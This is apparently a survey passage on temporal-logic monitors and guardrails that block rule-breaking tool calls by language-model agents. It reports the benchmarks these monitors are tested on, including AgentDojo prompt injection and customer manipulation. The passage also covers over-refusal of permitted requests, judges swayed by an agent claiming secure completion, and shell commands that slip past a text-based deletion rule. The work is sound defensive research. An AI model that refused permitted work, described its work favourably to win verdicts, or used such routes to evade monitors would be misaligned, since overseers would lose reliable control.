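Translating the original formula back into English gives something like "the agent sends nothing until it has reconfirmed". A reviewer who compares this with the policy can see that the condition about reading is missing. The model that translates it back should see only the formula, because if it also sees the original sentence, it may repeat the intended meaning instead of the formula's actual meaning. Reviewers could also look at short sessions like those in the table, which show the formula's consequences without requiring any knowledge of logic.

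Mistakes can also be hidden inside a proposition. The payment rule in Agent-C is meant to allow refunds to an existing gift card in the user's account, but the published formula only checks whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". It would also allow a refund to another customer's gift card, unless the refund tool rejected it. A reviewer could easily miss the difference because the back-translation, "the refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card", sounds close to the policy.

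Specialists also make such mistakes when they write formulas without a language model. The first version of the catalogue by Allegrini and colleagues specifies that the host agent should respond only after it has invoked every sub-task. But the accompanying formula required that if the host agent responded, it invoke every sub-task at every moment from then on. The revised version corrects this with a proposition that records whether each sub-task was invoked earlier.

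Reviewing formulas one at a time cannot reveal missing rules. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded traces of unsafe behaviour from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written operating procedures. Their rules detected 75.1% of the traces. The most influential proposition was whether the agent's main action had succeeded, but perfect information about it raised detection only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to gaps in the rules rather than errors in grounding.

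## Blocking tool calls that would violate a specification

A monitor between a language model and its tools can check each call before it runs. Schneider's monitors could only let a step through or halt the program, but a language model can generate an alternative when a call fails the check. Agent-C (Kamath et al., December 2025) makes the model write the call again. ContrAgent (Xiao et al., September 2026) shows the model what the rules require.

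Suppose the shop's agent has authenticated customer 17, who owns order 501, and now proposes a $30 refund on that order. No approval has come yet, so the call would violate requirement A.

### The refund in Agent-C

A language model writes a tool call token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. Agent-C intervenes while the model is still writing:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type, and has the model rewrite an argument that doesn't.
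2. When the call is complete, Agent-C runs the read-only lookups that the rules need, such as the owner of order 501.
3. It adds the call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula, and passes the formula to Z3, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true. Z3 succeeds if at least one finite continuation of the extended trace complies with every rule.
4. No later step can put an approval before this refund, so no such continuation exists. Agent-C discards the call, returns to the point where the tool's name began, and lets the model write again, with a penalty that makes the same call less likely.
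5. If the model now writes a request for approval, the request passes and runs.

After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message instead, which the model reads before its next step.

Backtracking within a call requires the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which commercial providers do not fully disclose. For their models, Agent-C waits for a complete call and resends the whole prompt if the call fails. Both versions enforce the same rules, but on retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, the resending version discarded an average of 257 tokens each time Agent-C called on the model, compared with 18 for the backtracking version. The agent also completed fewer tasks with resending, 36.5% instead of 42.1%.

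Repeating the same prompt may achieve little with some models. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0, a setting at which a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt. If its response changed after a blocked call, the error message was probably the main reason.

Because Z3 checks whole continuations, Agent-C can detect conflicts between rules early. Under C and a limit of one confirmation per session, it would discard a second refund once the agent had sent the one confirmation allowed. Each check is limited to two minutes, and Agent-C discards any call for which Z3 finds no compliant continuation in that time. A timeout may therefore block a legitimate call, but it doesn't let a violation through.

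### The refund in ContrAgent

ContrAgent waits for the finished call and then uses progression, which rewrites the formula after each step. Authentication leaves A unchanged, as ¬refund W approve. For the proposed refund, where "refund" is true and "approve" is false, the rewriting rule gives

false ∨ (false ∧ A) = false.

ContrAgent rejects the call before it runs, removes it from the trace and restores any counters that the call had changed. The model then receives a message that identifies the contract, explains the problem and, where possible, gives the required next action. Xiao and colleagues give the example "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first". In the shop, the model would learn from the message that it needs an approval, which it could request next. A contract can also specify a safe replacement for the call or a handover to a human.

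This method needs no token probabilities, and the checks are fast. On SOPBench, with 38 to 65 contracts loaded, the median check took 0.097 milliseconds. However, progression can detect a permanent violation late. In the example with two refunds and one permitted confirmation, ContrAgent would let the second refund through.

ContrAgent also checks each tool's result before the model sees it. It can withhold a result that violates a contract's assumption, such as an invalid refund limit from the approval service. But if the tool has already changed something, withholding its result does not reverse the change.

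### When a confirmation is still due

After the agent gets approval and pays the refund, C requires it to send a confirmation. The agent can always send one later, so neither system blocks other calls in the meantime.

ContrAgent's response to the missing confirmation depends on the deadline. Under a stricter rule, G(refund → X confirm), it would tell the model right after the refund to confirm next, and would reject any other action. Under C, it lets the agent continue until the session ends, then sends the model a message for each open obligation, asking it to act. If the confirmation still doesn't come, the contract's value becomes "fail".

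Requirement D falls between these cases. When only one action remains before the deadline, ContrAgent would reject anything except a confirmation. Unlike a halting monitor, it keeps the session open so that the model can send one. But it has no environment model, so if the mail service is down, the confirmation passes the check but is not sent.

These reminders work only if the model acts on them, and Xiao and colleagues do not report how often it does.

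Agent-C has no such reminder. In its formal model, a session ends when the model writes a reply to the user instead of a tool call. Agent-C then uses Z3 to check whether the trace may stop there. If a confirmation is still due, it ends the session with an error status, which reports the violation but does not prevent it. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends without this error complies with the rules.

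### Trigger rules and risk estimates

Some monitors for language-model agents do not use temporal logic. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. One rule asks the user to confirm any money transfer to someone outside the family. Other rules can stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. The language has no temporal operators, so requirement A would need a condition that searches the trace in ordinary program code. In a test on an agent that runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs, but the researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of them harmless. Under the rules, a simulated household robot completed no hazardous tasks, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

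*ProbGuard* (2025) deals with calls that break no rule but make a later violation likely. It groups recorded steps into abstract states and learns a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving between each pair of states. The monitor intervenes when the predicted risk passes a threshold. In the shop, it might learn from old sessions that refunds paid just after a maintenance notice tend to miss the deadline in D, without anyone writing an environment model. A PAC analysis estimates how far the learned probabilities may be from the true ones, but no estimate from past sessions can rule out a rare fault that never occurred in them. In tests, the delay was under 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving agents.

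### Agent-C on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They repeated the experiments three times and reported two main scores. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and utility is the share in which it both followed the policy and completed the task.

| Agent's model | Guardrail | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
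|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
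| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 23.5% | 11.3% | 34.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaGuard | 69.2% | 7.2% | 65.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | AgentSpec | 85.8% | 29.4% | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent-C | 100% | 42.1% | 100% | 39.3% |

Agent-C also had the highest scores in both domains with Qwen3-14B. Another guardrail achieved higher utility than Agent-C with only one open model, Qwen3-32B, where AgentSpec scored slightly higher on airline tasks.

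Blocking calls can help an agent finish its work. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles, and Qwen3-8B tried to look up the order before identifying him. Agent-C rejected the call, and the model then identified the customer and completed the exchange. Under DynaGuard, the same model disclosed the order details without identifying him, had many later calls rejected and never finished.

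Part of the gain also comes from how Kamath and colleagues define utility. An agent that completes a task after skipping the identity check gets no credit, so preventing the violation can raise utility even if the agent completes no additional tasks. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are small, between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points. The smallest, for Claude on airline tasks, is about as large as the reported variation between runs.

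Kamath and colleagues left AgentSpec and DynaGuard out of the table for the two commercial models because, they say, neither guardrail can guarantee conformance. They also wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the comparison depends partly on how well they used a rival system. In one test, AgentSpec let Qwen3-14B open an order that did not belong to the authenticated customer. Kamath and colleagues argue that systems like AgentSpec cannot express rules about data held by the tools. But AgentSpec's conditions are program code, so a developer could probably add one that looks up the order's owner.

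The differences were larger when the customer tried to manipulate the agent. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 such conversations for each domain, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund for another person's order. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail conversations and 11.8% of the airline ones, and GPT-5 did so in 3.9% and 2.0%. With Agent-C, neither model completed any. Claude kept to the policy in only 23.5% of the retail conversations, less often than any of the three Qwen3 models, although it did best on ordinary retail tasks. Tests with cooperative customers therefore don't reliably predict how a model behaves when a customer tries to manipulate it.

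Agent-C also increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B, from 333 seconds without a guardrail to 480. The average was 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard.

### What "100% conformance" covers

The proof implies a conformance score of 100% if the program works correctly and the scoring uses the same rules as the monitor. The score therefore confirms that Agent-C enforces its formulas, but not that the formulas cover the whole policy. The retail policy also forbids the agent from making up information or giving subjective recommendations, and Agent-C's rules about tool calls cannot detect either. Because the agent itself reports the customer's consent through `action_confirmed`, an agent that misread a hesitant answer as a yes would still conform.

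Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, where the starting values combine ordinary and adversarial conversations. The paper's abstract gives Claude's utility as 71.8% without Agent-C and 75.2% with it, but weighting the detailed results by the number of tasks gives 66.1% and 69.3%. The gain is about three percentage points either way.

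Both commercial models date from 2025. A newer model might need less correction on ordinary tasks, so the improvements may not carry over to it, although the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

### ContrAgent on SOPBench

Two of the three researchers behind ContrAgent work at Sponsio Labs, which develops software for enforcing contracts on agents. The researchers built ContrAgent from the company's open-source program and have published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

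SOPBench covers seven customer-service domains, including a bank, a library and a hotel. Some tasks request actions that the written operating procedure permits, and others request actions it forbids. Xiao and colleagues define success as the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks that it does not carry out. They ran 40 tasks per domain with the model gemini-2.5-flash, in three trials.

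| Setup | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Model with the procedure in its prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second model judges each call against the procedure | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The unguarded model scored 32% on safety, but it never saw the procedure, so this figure does not measure disobedience. The prompted model and the judge were safe but refused many permitted requests. ContrAgent avoided nearly all of this loss. In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after receiving the message about a blocked call.

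SOPBench procedures contain between 1 and 17 constraints, and the results depend heavily on this number. Each cell below gives success, then safety.

| Constraints | No procedure | Prompt | Second model | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93% / 79% | 87% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 78% / 100% |
| 3–4 | 82% / 44% | 62% / 98% | 26% / 98% | 77% / 100% |
| 5–6 | 84% / 29% | 73% / 83% | 12% / 100% | 86% / 100% |
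| 7–9 | 90% / 10% | 48% / 90% | 12% / 100% | 83% / 92% |
| 10 or more | 100% / 0% | 18% / 84% | 6% / 96% | 100% / 100% |

For procedures with one or two constraints, prompting had a higher success rate than ContrAgent and was equally safe, so a monitor may be unnecessary there, at least if the model follows its prompt. As procedures grew longer, the prompted model refused more permitted requests, while ContrAgent's results showed no such decline. With the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, prompting reached only 45% safety, while ContrAgent still reached 98%. ContrAgent's success rate, however, fell from 90% to 68%, because blocking violations doesn't make a weak model better at the task.

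SOPBench is also a favourable setting for ContrAgent. Each procedure comes with a graph of its constraints and exact numerical thresholds, so translating it into contracts takes much less interpretation than translating a policy document would. The comparison also leaves out an agent with both the written procedure and the monitor, the setup most companies would probably deploy.

In the earlier replay of recorded SOPBench runs, the contracts detected only 54.7% of the 95 unsafe runs by gemini-2.5-flash, the same model that reached 98% safety in the live test. One possible explanation is that the recorded agents had read the procedure and made only subtler mistakes, while the live agent had not read it and broke rules that are easy to check. If so, the monitor would add less protection for an agent that already knows the policy. False alarms were rare in the replay. The contracts flagged fewer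 than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models, and the highest rate was 4.5%.

### ContrAgent on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests a different threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a search result that the agent reads through a tool. For this test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models instead of running new agents, and checked which calls ContrAgent would have blocked.

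Their contracts block a call that changes something if its target, such as a recipient's address, came from a tool's output rather than from the user and is outside the set of legitimate targets for the task. Across all models, these contracts reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate work.

A second version, which Xiao and colleagues call "trace-learned", reduced the share to 1.7%. They extracted its contracts, including the attackers' addresses, from recordings of the attacks and then tested it on the same attacks. A contract that lists an attacker's address will stop that attacker, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle a new one. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the first version's result as the real one.

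For the model gpt-4o, they also compare ContrAgent with other defences, whose results they took from AgentDojo's published figures.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when there is no attack | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | none |
| Repeating the user's request in the prompt | 27.8% | 85.5% | longer prompt |
| ContrAgent, first version | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
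| Classifier that detects injected text | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |
| LlamaFirewall, a guardrail system | 1.75% | not given | about 100 ms |
| ContrAgent, trace-learned | 0.79% | 72.6% | 0.16 ms |

If the trace-learned version is excluded, ContrAgent is the fastest of the defences that check calls, but removing unneeded tools stopped more attacks and left the agent equally useful. A delay of half a second per call matters little in a customer-service chat, where the model often takes longer than that to answer.

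The first version also depended on the benchmark's reference solutions, which list the changes each task should make. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets from these solutions, but a shop would have no reference solution for a new request. It could approve certain targets in advance, such as payment methods already on the customer's account, but it would then wrongly block calls that used a legitimate target missing from its list.

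The replay also ends at the first blocked call, at which point Xiao and colleagues count the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. A live agent might recover and finish the task, as Qwen3-8B did with the tea kettles, so the replay may underestimate usefulness. But the hidden instructions would still be in the agent's context, and it might try to carry them out in a way that the contracts allow. Measuring how often each happens would require a live test.

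Of the attacks that the first version missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others changed what it told the user. In the shop, for example, hidden text in a product review might cause the agent to tell a customer that the deadline for returns has passed. The agent would then pay no refund, and its trace would satisfy A to D. The other 18% of missed attacks led the agent to make a harmful call using only legitimate values.

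## Scoring and training agents on whole traces

A shop can also apply its formulas to finished sessions, either to compare models or to train one. Most benchmarks score an agent on the result alone, such as the final state of a database. Under such a score, the two sessions from the beginning look the same:

- authenticate, approve, refund, confirm
- authenticate, refund, approve, confirm

Both sessions end with an approved, paid and confirmed refund. But in the second, the agent paid before getting approval, which violates requirement A. If the request had been refused, the agent would already have sent the money.

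### Correct results from forbidden procedures

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge whether a trace follows them. In one airline session from τ²-bench, a customer asked the agent to find and cancel flights she had booked by mistake. The agent cancelled the right two reservations and got full marks from the benchmark. AgentPex gave the trace 85 out of 100. It gave the agent's replies the same score, citing four minor lapses of style, such as a subjective comment. It also flagged four messages in which the agent both wrote to the customer and called a tool, which the airline's policy forbids. Finally, it flagged the agent for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them, although that step came from AgentPex's own predicted plan for the task.

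Xiao and colleagues cite AgentPex's finding that 83% of the Claude traces with full marks broke at least one procedural rule. AgentPex extracted more than 100 rules for the airline domain alone, so a trace can easily break one. The figure also does not show how serious the violations were.

Xiao and colleagues then measured compliance on τ²-bench by replaying 4,464 recorded traces through ContrAgent's 37 rules, without a language-model judge. Their combined score counts a task only if the agent reached the correct result in all four attempts and broke no rule in any of them. Each cell in the table below gives the share of tasks with four correct results, then the combined score.

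| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6% / 0% | 36.0% / 0% | 25.4% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7, with one rule removed | 59.6% / 59% | 36.0% / 26% | 25.4% / 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% / 46.5% | 40.0% / 28.0% | 19.3% / 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6% / 13.2% | 26.0% / 14.0% | 17.5% / 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% / 41.2% | 38.0% / 30.0% | 26.3% / 12.3% |

The removed rule is again the one against combining text and a tool call in the same turn, which Claude 3.7 broke in 97–99% of its successful traces. Without this rule, Claude moves from last place to first in retail. Claude would still rank first even if the other models' scores also rose, because none of them had four correct results on more than 52.6% of tasks.

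The zeros therefore reflect a single habit that probably does customers little harm. Other violations look more serious, such as o4-mini acting before it looked up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful telecom traces. The combined scores may also be too high, because the 37 rules leave out every rule that needs facts from the database.

### A score with weights

An all-or-nothing score treats a breach of etiquette like a skipped identity check. *AgentLTL* instead gives each constraint a weight. The compliance score of a trace is

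C = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints).

In one of its published runs, an agent uses three arithmetic tools. It gets the numbers 8, 2 and 46 from `tool_a` and calls `tool_b` on each number, getting 11 every time. It then passes the three results to `tool_d`, which adds them to get 33. Suppose another agent calls `tool_b` only once, gets 11, guesses the other two results and passes three 11s to `tool_d`.

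| Constraint | Weight | Full procedure | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls `tool_a` | 2 | kept | kept |
| `tool_a` comes before `tool_d` | 3 | kept | kept |
| At least three calls process list items | 3 | kept | violated |
| At least three calls go to `tool_b` | 3 | kept | violated |
| `tool_b` comes before `tool_d` | 4 | kept | kept |
| The agent calls `tool_d` | 2 | kept | kept |

Both agents answer 33. The first scores 1, and the second scores 1 − 6/17, or about 0.65. An agent that guessed 33 without calling any tool would score 0. One that made all five calls and then reported 34 would still score 1, because these constraints do not test the final answer.

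The constraints fall into six layers, each with its own weight:

| Layer | What it checks | Weight | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choice of branch | 2 | A large refund goes to the supervisor, not to the automatic system |
| 2 | Arguments given in the task | 1.5 | The refund names the order that the customer named |
| 3 | Order of the whole sequence | 4 | Authenticate, approve, refund and confirm occur in this order |
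| 4 | Order of individual pairs | 3 | The second approval comes before the second refund |
| 5 | Number of calls | 3 | The agent pays exactly one refund |
| 6 | Exact arguments, including computed ones | 1 | The refund equals the price minus the return fee |

Layers 3 to 5 account for about 73% of the benchmark's total weight. Layer 6 has the lowest weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later argument wrong.

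A shop would have to adapt these tests. The built-in test for "approve before refund" compares the first call to each tool and is false if either call is missing. A session in which the customer only asks a question would therefore fail the test, even though it satisfies A. The language also has LTL operators, so the shop could write A directly.

Weights also make serious violations easy to overlook. An agent that pays an unapproved refund loses only that rule's share of the total, so it may still score 0.8. The weighted score is useful for comparing and training models, but a shop that wants to know whether a session was acceptable should check the individual rules.

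### Ordering is the weakest layer

The *AgentLTL* benchmark has twelve templates, which are procedures built from loops, branches and lists. In one, the agent calls `tool_a` with 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds each even result once and each odd result twice, and stops when the total reaches a target. If the target is 10 and the first two results are 2 and 5, the total is 2 + 2 × 5 = 12, so the agent stops after two calls. A program runs each procedure to produce the correct trace, the answer and the constraints. The correct traces contain 2 to 50 calls across five difficulty levels.

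Seven models each made 360 runs without any blocking. For every model, the order of the whole sequence was the weakest layer, with pass rates from 11% to 69%. The order of pairs was the next weakest, at 14% to 81%. Pass rates for all other layers were at least 65%.

Compliance and correct answers often did not go together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the whole sequence. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance score, 0.874, but answered only 43% of tasks correctly. *AgentLTL* attributes many of the ordering failures to models sending several calls at once when the procedure requires them one after another.

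Some of this reordering may be harmless. The benchmark's tools have no memory and always return the same result for the same input, so swapping two independent calls cannot change the answer. In the shop, swapping two calls can send money out before anyone has approved it. The benchmark shows that models often ignore a prescribed order, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so when the order affects the outcome.

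### Warning the agent or ending its run

The same constraints can block calls during a run, as long as a finite prefix can prove a violation. *AgentLTL* compares two ways of responding:

- Block-and-warn stops the call and sends the model a warning. If the model's very next call is identical, the call runs.
- Soft-block also stops the call and reports the violation, but it ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

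Each cell gives the compliance score, then the share of correct answers.

| Model | No blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 32.5% | 0.717 / 30.0% | 0.623 / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 50.8% | 0.961 / 91.1% | 0.877 / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 43.3% | 0.829 / 40.3% | 0.799 / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 55.6% | 0.867 / 78.6% | 0.530 / 32.5% |
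| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 98.9% | 0.896 / 84.2% | 0.937 / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 94.4% | 0.823 / 71.1% | 0.739 / 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 82.8% | 0.891 / 76.7% | 0.724 / 59.7% |

According to the paper's text, soft-block is the worst setting for four of the seven models, but its tables show three by compliance and five by correct answers. Soft-block does poorly because a run that ends early never reaches its remaining steps. Every required call that is still missing then counts as a violation, and the agent has no chance to work out the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 65% of the branch checks without blocking, 89% under block-and-warn and 21% under soft-block.

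Most of these violations were probably correctable, since models repeated a blocked call after only about 2% of warnings. But a corrected call did not always lead to a correct answer. Block-and-warn raised compliance for five models and lowered the share of correct answers for five. The average share of correct answers rose by about two percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made large gains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 23 points, perhaps because the warnings disrupted a method that already worked.

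Neither mode would suit the shop as it stands. Block-and-warn would let an unapproved refund through if the agent requested it twice. Soft-block would prevent this, but it could end a session after a refund and before the confirmation, which would violate C.

### Training a small model on the score

The compliance score can also serve as a reward. Each trace ends, so the agent can receive the reward once per run, without the difficulties of discounting over an infinite trace. *AgentLTL* tests this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt each task several times, here 16, and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The reward for an attempt is

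R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e^(−d).

C is the compliance score. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The last term measures how close the trace is to the correct one. The distance d is a weighted count of the changes needed to turn one trace into the other. A missing call, an extra call or a wrong tool adds 1 to d, and the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5.

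The earlier shortcut omits two calls, so d = 2. Its reward would be 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.14, or about 0.61, while the full procedure receives 1. The reward therefore favors making all the calls even when the model can guess the answer.

The training set had 300 tasks from 15 simplified templates. The first four rows of this table are held-out tests of similar length, and the last is the full benchmark.

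| Test | Tasks | Correct answers, before and after | Compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained templates with new numbers | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
| The same, some with an extra call at the start or end | 100 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 0.619 → 0.769 |
| Two templates left out of training | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Trained templates with renamed tools | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
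| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

The gains of 38 percentage points on unseen templates and renamed tools suggest that the model learned something about following procedures, rather than memorising sequences of tool names. On the full benchmark, part of the gain may simply come from making fewer calls. The untrained model averaged 50.5 calls per run, often looping, while the trained one averaged 9.1. Fewer calls cannot explain the gains on the four held-out tests, where the number of calls hardly changed.

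One benchmark template has no counterpart in the training set and needs two tools the model had never used. The share of correct answers on it rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. *AgentLTL* treats this as its best evidence of a transferable skill, but a single template is a narrow basis for that claim.

Training did not help with the hardest control flow. On a template with one loop inside another, where each inner result determines the next tool, the trained model still answered 0% of tasks correctly. A reward based on partial compliance gives little guidance when the model can't produce even part of the procedure. On a simplified nested loop, training reduced the model's correct answers from six out of seven to one. The paper attributes this to the untrained model producing very short traces that met the constraints without running the loop. That would explain the high compliance score, but not the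 six correct answers.

The experiment used one small model and tools that never fail or return ambiguous results. A larger model can recall or guess more answers, so the shortcut may be harder to remove by training. *AgentLTL* also reports no training run without the compliance term, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the temporal constraints and how much from rewarding correct answers and similarity to the correct trace.

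### Rules that a refusal satisfies

An agent can sometimes get a perfect score by doing nothing, just as an idle agent satisfies requirements A to D. *AgentLTL* ran into this problem in a second experiment, where three models answered questions about 16 public Python repositories, such as which file defines a given function. The rule was that every file path, function or other identifier in the answer must also appear in a file the agent had opened:

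∀e ∈ entities(answer): e ∈ entities(opened files).

The answer "I don't know" contains no identifiers. A statement about all members of an empty set is true, so the refusal satisfies the rule vacuously.

A strict prompt told the models to answer only from files they had read and otherwise to refuse. For Gemma-4-31B, it raised the share of answers that satisfied the rule from 1.6% to 13.1%, but 71% of the passing answers were refusals, compared with 92% for Qwen3.5-397B. At most 4.1% of answers were both correct and supported by an opened file, for any model or prompt.

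Refusing may be the right response when the agent has found nothing, so the rule should not simply forbid it. The evaluator could count refusals separately, or add a requirement that the agent eventually names a file whenever the repository contains the answer. The requirement works only when someone already knows the answer.

The rule also produces both false passes and false failures. An agent passes if it opens the wrong file and names it, because the path appears in the record, but fails if it names the right file after seeing the path only in a directory listing. Many of the failed answers took the path from a listing in this way, so an unsupported answer did not necessarily come from the model's memory.

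### Fixed rules and language-model judges

A language model that reads the trace might notice such mistakes. In the repository experiment, a judge that saw the question, the trace and the answer found 6.4% of answers fully supported, compared with 20.9% under the fixed rule. The two gave the same verdict on 77.6% of traces, but mostly because both rejected the large majority. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.09.

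R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of agents at work, allows a more direct comparison. An evaluator has to identify the 301 unsafe records. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts from the benchmark's list of risk types and replayed the records through ContrAgent. ContrAgent detected 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for humans.

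These results don't show that fixed rules beat judges in general. GPT-4o is an old model, and the contracts came from the same list of risks that defines the benchmark. AgentAuditor, a judge that uses a Gemini 2 model and consults a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. ContrAgent missed about 39 of the 301 unsafe records. Recognizing those as unsafe required understanding the meaning of what the agent did or wrote, which a check on tool calls cannot assess.

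Fixed rules have a clearer advantage in consistency. Fu and colleagues changed the wording of 800 traces without changing any tool call, result or effect on the environment. When they added a sentence to the agent's final answer claiming that it had completed the task securely, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge changed its verdict on task completion in 16.0% of traces and its verdict on security in 10.1%. At least one of four such changes altered the completion verdict in 38.5% of traces and the security verdict in 25.4%, but none altered an LTL verdict.

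That last result follows from the design, because the altered text is not an input to the formulas. Some of the judge's reversals may be random, since Fu and colleagues report no test in which the judge read the same trace twice. Still, an agent trained against such a judge could learn to get better verdicts by describing its work more favourably.

A checker that gives consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Fu and colleagues had a language model write 956 formulas for what counts as completing a task, then checked a sample by hand and revised 128, mostly because they were too strict. Without those corrections, the checker would have failed agents that completed a task in a valid way that the formula did not allow.

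## Whether trace specifications scale to open-ended agents

The shop's agent has four tools and a written refund policy. An open-ended agent might have a shell, through which it can run any program on a computer, and an instruction as broad as "sort out the problems with our order system". Whether temporal specifications scale to such an agent depends on whether the growth is in the length of the traces, the number of rules, the range of actions, the variety of tasks or the number of agents.

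### Longer traces and more rules

Long traces are the easiest problem to handle. In ContrAgent, the work per step depends on the formulas and their propositions, not on how many steps came before, and Xiao and colleagues can replay recorded traces in time proportional to trace length. Agent-C scales less well because it translates the whole trace into a formula at every call. Its rule that a refund needs an earlier authentication of the order's owner compares each step with every earlier one, which makes 499,500 pairs at step 1,000 unless the program can discard most of them first. Each check must finish within two minutes. These conclusions follow from the algorithms, not from measurements on traces that long, and the longest correct trace in the *AgentLTL* benchmark has 50 calls.

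Extra rules also add little checking time when each has its own monitor. ContrAgent's median check took 0.0052 milliseconds with one contract and 0.097 milliseconds with 38 to 65, and only 1% of checks with the larger sets took more than 0.272 milliseconds. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of contracts, 1,000 contracts would take about 2 milliseconds per call, far less than a language model takes to write the call. ContrAgent also stayed safe on procedures with many constraints.

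Finding conflicts between rules takes more computation. A joint monitor for 50 rules with three states each could need up to 3⁵⁰ states, about 7 × 10²³, although a trace might never reach most of them. ContrAgent's test for conflicting rules can also take exponential time in the worst case, but it runs before deployment, so it doesn't slow down the agent.

The human work required is probably the tighter limit on scaling. Someone has to write each rule, check the formula for translation errors and notice which rules are missing. Xiao and colleagues blame missing rules for ContrAgent's failures to detect unsafe SOPBench traces.

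### Rules about commands and rules about effects

A refund tool does one thing, so a test on the tool's name identifies every refund. A shell tool runs commands given as text, and countless different commands can have the same effect. Suppose the shop's agent now also maintains the server and must not delete any file in the `orders` folder. The shop could write a rule on the command text that blocks any command containing both `rm` (the usual command for deleting files) and `orders`. Or it could write a rule on the effect that blocks any attempt to delete a file in that folder, whichever program makes it.

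| Command | What it does | Rule on the text | Rule on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm orders/501.txt` | deletes the file | blocks | blocks |
| `find orders -name 501.txt -delete` | deletes the file | allows | blocks |
| `python3 -c "import os; os.remove('orders/501.txt')"` | deletes the file | allows | blocks |
| `cd orders`, then `rm 501.txt` | deletes the file in two steps | allows | blocks the second step |
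| `sh cleanup.sh` | runs a script that deletes the file | allows | blocks |
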